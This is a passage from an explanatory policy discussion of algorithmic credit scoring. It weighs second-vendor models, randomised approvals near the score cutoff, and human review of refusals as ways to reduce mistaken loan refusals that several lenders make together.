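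A second, different model also gives bad borrowers another chance, so lenders may tighten their cutoffs. It may also be less accurate. The main objection is that models from different vendors often make similar errors, especially if both vendors use the same credit files. A cap on each vendor's market share would be simple to enforce but might not reduce these shared errors. A loan buyer such as Fannie Mae would do better to test how often two scores misjudge the same borrowers before treating the second as a real alternative.

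**Random decisions near the cutoff.** Jain, Creel and Wilson argued in 2024 that decisions should often be partly random when machine learning is used to allocate scarce resources. Suppose three lenders use the same score, and 200 good applicants score close to the cutoff, half just above it and half just below. With a fixed cutoff, all three lenders refuse the 100 below. If each lender independently approved a random half of the 200 instead, each applicant would have a 0.5³ = 12.5% chance of three refusals, and about 25 would go without a loan.

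That improvement comes from extra lending. The lenders would also approve more of the bad borrowers who score close to the cutoff. To lend no more than before, each could approve only about 21% of the group, and 100 good applicants would again get no loan. The lottery would then change which good applicants miss out, but not how many. It would still help over time, because people who lose could win the next time they apply, while a fixed cutoff refuses the same people until their scores change.

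With a lottery, someone may lose to an applicant with a worse score, though this matters less near the cutoff, where small differences in score predict little about repayment. A lender would also have trouble giving a specific reason for a random refusal, and a mortgage lender can't easily approve a loan that Fannie Mae won't buy. But lenders would learn how often people just below the cutoff repay, which regulators need to know to count mistaken refusals.

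**Human review of refusals.** A lender could have an employee review each refusal. Suppose 250 bad borrowers apply alongside the 1,000 good ones, each lender refuses 200 from each group, and a review costs $100. Reviewing all 400 refusals would cost a lender $40,000. If reviewers reversed 30% of the 200 mistaken refusals, the lender would make 60 more good loans, at a review cost of about $670 per loan, not counting losses from any bad borrowers the reviewers also approved.

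The benefit to applicants depends on whether reviewers at different lenders help different people. Suppose each lender's reviewer would still refuse 70% of the 60 good applicants whom all three lenders refused. If the reviewers' decisions were unrelated, about 21 applicants (0.7³, or 34%) would still have no loan. If all the reviewers helped the same people, 42 would have no loan.

Human reviewers may well agree with the software and with each other. The Board's 2026 consultation warns that *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a computer's output, can weaken human review, and that involving a person doesn't guarantee effective oversight. A reviewer who sees only the score and the file behind it has little reason to overturn the decision. New evidence, such as rent receipts or a landlord's reference, would give the reviewer a reason, but only if the firm has to consider it. In the SafeRent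 case, Mary Louis's references made no difference.
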